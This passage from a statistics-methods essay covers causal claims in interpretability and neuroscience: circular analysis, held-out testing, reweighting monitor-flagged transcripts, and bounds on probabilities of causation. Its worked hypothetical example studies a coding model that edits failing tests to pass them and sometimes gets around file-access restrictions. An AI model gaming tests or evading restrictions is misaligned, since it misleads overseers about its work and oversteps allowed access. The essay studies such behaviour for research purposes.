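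None of these controls tests specificity. To test it, researchers have to measure other behaviours under the same intervention, as Li and Subramani did with their circuits.

### Choosing a component on one set of data and testing it on another

Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 components on 50 cases, half of them positive, and none of the components is related to the behaviour. Each component's correlation with the behaviour will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 0.14. Roughly one unrelated component in 5,000 will have a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the researcher should expect about two among the 10,000. The best component will therefore correlate with the behaviour at about 0.5. Judged alone, this would look like strong evidence of a relationship, with a *p*-value of about 0.0002, but the component's expected correlation in 50 new cases is zero.

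In neuroscience, *circular analysis*, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose a component and to measure its effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the studies (42%) and could not tell whether another 20 contained one.

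They also showed how large the distortion can be. People looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected the voxels in one part of the brain whose responses differed between at least two conditions. They then trained a program on the odd-numbered scanning runs to tell from these voxels which judgement a person was making, and tested it on the even-numbered runs. The program was right more than 90% of the time, but it did just as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

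The researchers chose the voxels in this analysis using all the runs, so the test was not independent, even though the program never trained on the runs used to test it. When they chose voxels from the training runs alone, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and at recognising the judgement from the real data. The program could still recognise the kind of object about 75% of the time. The circular analysis had therefore inflated accuracy for both the judgement and the kind of object, but only the result for the kind of object was real.

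Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all 57 papers reached the wrong conclusion. The circular analysis was sometimes incidental to a paper's main claim, and many of the distortions may have been small.

The remedy is to choose the component on one part of the data and measure its effect on another. If cases are scarce, the researcher can use each case for both purposes in turn (*cross-validation*), but has to choose the component afresh in every round. Choosing on fewer cases makes the researcher more likely to pick a useless component. With 25 cases instead of 50, the best of 10,000 unrelated components would correlate with the behaviour at about 0.7 by chance. The separate test would usually reveal the mistake, but the researcher would have used the test data on the wrong component.

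Interpretability researchers can usually write more prompts, so they can easily test a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. Li and Subramani found their circuits on 1,000 prompts per task and tested them on another 200. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses three separate sets of prompts: one to choose the attention heads, another to construct the values that replace their activations, and a third to measure the effect. The aim is to keep names and sentence templates from recurring across the stages, since randomly splitting near-identical prompts produces sets that are hardly independent.

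Eftekharizadeh adds a stricter rule for choosing where in a model to intervene. If researchers try every layer and report the one where the intervention worked best, that result can't also serve as an independent test. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh instead chose the layer from which a program could best read the cue, judged on questions kept out of the final test. He made this choice before looking at the effect of any intervention, and analysed the final test questions once.

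In one model, removing the chosen direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. Without the test questions, the first result would have been reported as a finding.

Eftekharizadeh acknowledges a drawback of the rule. Information that comes from the prompt is easiest to read in layers close to the prompt, and the rule chose very early layers in two of the models. A model may use that information in a different layer, so a negative result at the chosen layer means only that the study has not established an effect there.

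Separating the data also does nothing about selection on the behaviour, since both parts may contain only positives.

### When negatives are scarce or missing

Researchers who can examine only a few cases, and want most of them to be positives, can still estimate population rates if they know each case's chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to make suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, then weight each item by one divided by its chance of selection. They also give every item some chance of selection. The score affects how likely an item is to be reviewed, but not whether it counts as a violation.

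Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million transcripts. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, each representing 10, and 1,000 of the unflagged ones, each representing 990. They find misconduct in 50 of the flagged transcripts and one of the unflagged ones, so the estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,490 cases. Two thirds of that estimate comes from a single transcript. If the reviewers had missed it, the estimate would have been 500.

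Statisticians summarise the loss of precision from uneven weights by the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 1,020 for the 2,000 transcripts the reviewers read. For rare behaviours even that figure overstates the precision, which depends mostly on how many positives the reviewers find outside the flagged group. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the same approach on a small scale. People checked an automatic judge's labels on a sample with extra cases from rare categories, and the results were then weighted to correct for the oversampling.

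Weighting cannot correct for the absence of cases that had no chance of entering the sample. If reviewers read only flagged transcripts, reweighting those transcripts cannot account for misconduct that the monitor missed.

When the chances of selection are unknown, outside data may still allow a correction. Under the condition given by Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, the researcher needs measured variables such that, given these and the component's state, selection does not depend on the behaviour. The researcher also needs to know how common each value of those variables is in the population. Suppose reviewers mostly read long transcripts and, with a certain component active, misconduct occurs in 20% of long runs and 2% of short ones. If 80% of the reviewed runs with that component active are long, reviewers will find misconduct in 16.4% of those runs. If only 10% of runs with the component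 active are long in ordinary use, the correct rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%.

*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) extends this kind of correction to experiments on a biased sample. In either setting, the correction depends on an accurate causal diagram, and researchers can rarely detect errors in the diagram from the biased data.

Reweighting also can't correct a sample that contains only positives, because the behaviour occurs in 100% of long runs and 100% of short ones, and reweighting those figures gives 100% again. But researchers don't need a sample of negatives if they know how common both the behaviour and the component are. Suppose the component is active in 95% of positives and 14% of all cases, and the behaviour occurs in 10% of all cases. The probability of the behaviour when the component is active, P(B | C), is then 0.095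 ÷ 0.14, or 68%, and the component must be active in 5% of negatives. A company could be in this position if its software logs a feature's activity in every run but nobody has read most of the runs. The calculation requires the sampled positives to be typical of all positives and both rates to come from the same population.

### Ranges instead of single values

If a component might prevent the behaviour in some cases and cause it in others, even a large sample of cases with and without the behaviour gives only a range for the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl derived the narrowest range that recordings and an experiment can justify together.

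In the earlier example, an animal pressed a lever 160 times with a region active and 40 times with it inactive across one set of trials. In an equally large set with the region silenced, it pressed only 80 times. The probability of necessity was 0.75, assuming that the region's activity never prevents a press. Of the 80 presses, 40 came from trials in which the region would have been inactive anyway. Under the assumption, the other 40 would have happened whether or not the region was active. But they might all be new presses that the activity would have suppressed. In that case, none of the 160 presses made with the region active would have occurred without that activity, and the probability is 1. Without the assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

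Tian and Pearl's own example is more surprising. In an imaginary experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die if given a drug and 14 in 1,000 die if not. Outside the experiment, where patients choose, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. A man who chose the drug has died, and a court wants to know whether he would have lived without it. Based on the experiment alone, the probability that he would have lived seems to be only (16 − 14) ÷ 16, or 12.5%.

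Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, half do, and 30 die. The experiment implies that 28 would die if nobody took it. Since 28 of the deaths are already among non-users, both of the users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. The probability of sufficiency lies between 0.002 and 0.031. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and real data would seldom give such a definite answer. Without the assumption of no confounding, neither the experiment nor the records alone would have narrowed the probability of necessity at all.

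*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds on a probability of causation. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, give formulas for causes and outcomes with more than two values, which suit components whose activity varies by degree. These methods are more useful for brains than for language models, because researchers can often rerun a language model on the same case with the component ablated and count how often the behaviour still occurs.

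### One study carried through

Suppose a coding model sometimes edits a failing test to make it pass, instead of fixing the program. Researchers read 100 runs in which it did this, search thousands of features, and find one that is active in 90 of the runs. They draft the claim "This feature causes test editing."

The researchers first collect 400 new cases of the behaviour and find the feature active in 320 of them, or 80%. The original 90% was partly luck, because they had picked the feature for its high count. The 80 cases without the feature show that it isn't strictly necessary for the behaviour.

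Next they need the base rate. An automatic judge flags 1.1% of all runs that involve a failing test. Hand checks show that it catches 80% of real edits and wrongly flags 0.3% of other runs, so the true rate is (0.011 − 0.003) ÷ (0.8 − 0.003), or about 1%. They then draw 1,000 negatives at random and find the feature active in 100. The odds ratio is 36. Test editing occurs in 7.5% of runs with the feature active and 0.22% of runs without it. They can now claim that test editing is about 33 times as likely when this feature is active, but still unusual.

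The feature may only respond to hard tasks, which also make the model more likely to cheat. To check, the researchers pair each of the 400 positives with a negative on a similar task after the same number of failed attempts. The feature is active in 200 of these controls, a far higher share than among ordinary negatives. It is active only in the positive in 160 pairs, and only in the control in 40. The odds ratio for matched pairs is 160 divided by 40, so it falls from 36 to 4. If the feature itself makes attempts fail, matching on failed attempts hides part of its effect. The researchers can't tell from the pairs whether this happens, so they intervene on the feature.

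In a hypothetical experiment, a model always chooses its most probable next word and its test environment is also deterministic, so an unmodified rerun repeats the original exactly. The researchers restart the runs shortly before the point where an edit occurred or might have occurred.

| Runs | Number | Edits after changing the feature | Edits after changing a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives with the feature active, now ablated | 320 | 192 | 304 |
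| Negatives with the feature inactive, now switched on | 900 | 18 | 2 |
| Negatives with the feature active, now ablated | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the feature prevents 128 of 320 edits, so the probability of necessity is 0.40. Applied to the recordings, the formula that assumes no confounding would have given 0.97. Ablating a random feature prevents 16 edits, so some of the effect may come from general disruption. Switching the feature on produces an edit in 2% of the runs that had neither the feature active nor an edit, so the probability of sufficiency is about 0.02.

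In 10,000 runs there are about 100 edits, 80 of them with the feature active, and ablation would prevent 32. But there are also 990 runs like those in the last row, where the feature is active and the model behaves well. Finding no new edits in 100 of these is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. At that rate, ablation would cause about 30 new edits across the 990 runs, cancelling nearly all of the benefit. The researchers therefore ablate the feature in 3,000 more such runs and find three edits. This rate implies about one new edit across the 990 runs, for a net reduction of about 31.

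Finally, they test whether ablating the feature affects other behaviours. It barely changes how many ordinary tasks the model completes. But in 200 runs where the model got around a restriction on which files it could open, ablating the feature stops it 70 times, while ablating a random feature stops it only 10 times. The effect is nearly as large as on test editing, so the feature isn't specific to tests.

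They can defend the claim "In runs with a failing test, this feature contributes to some of the model's workarounds. Ablating it would prevent about 30% of test edits, and switching it on where it was inactive would cause a test edit about 2% of the time."
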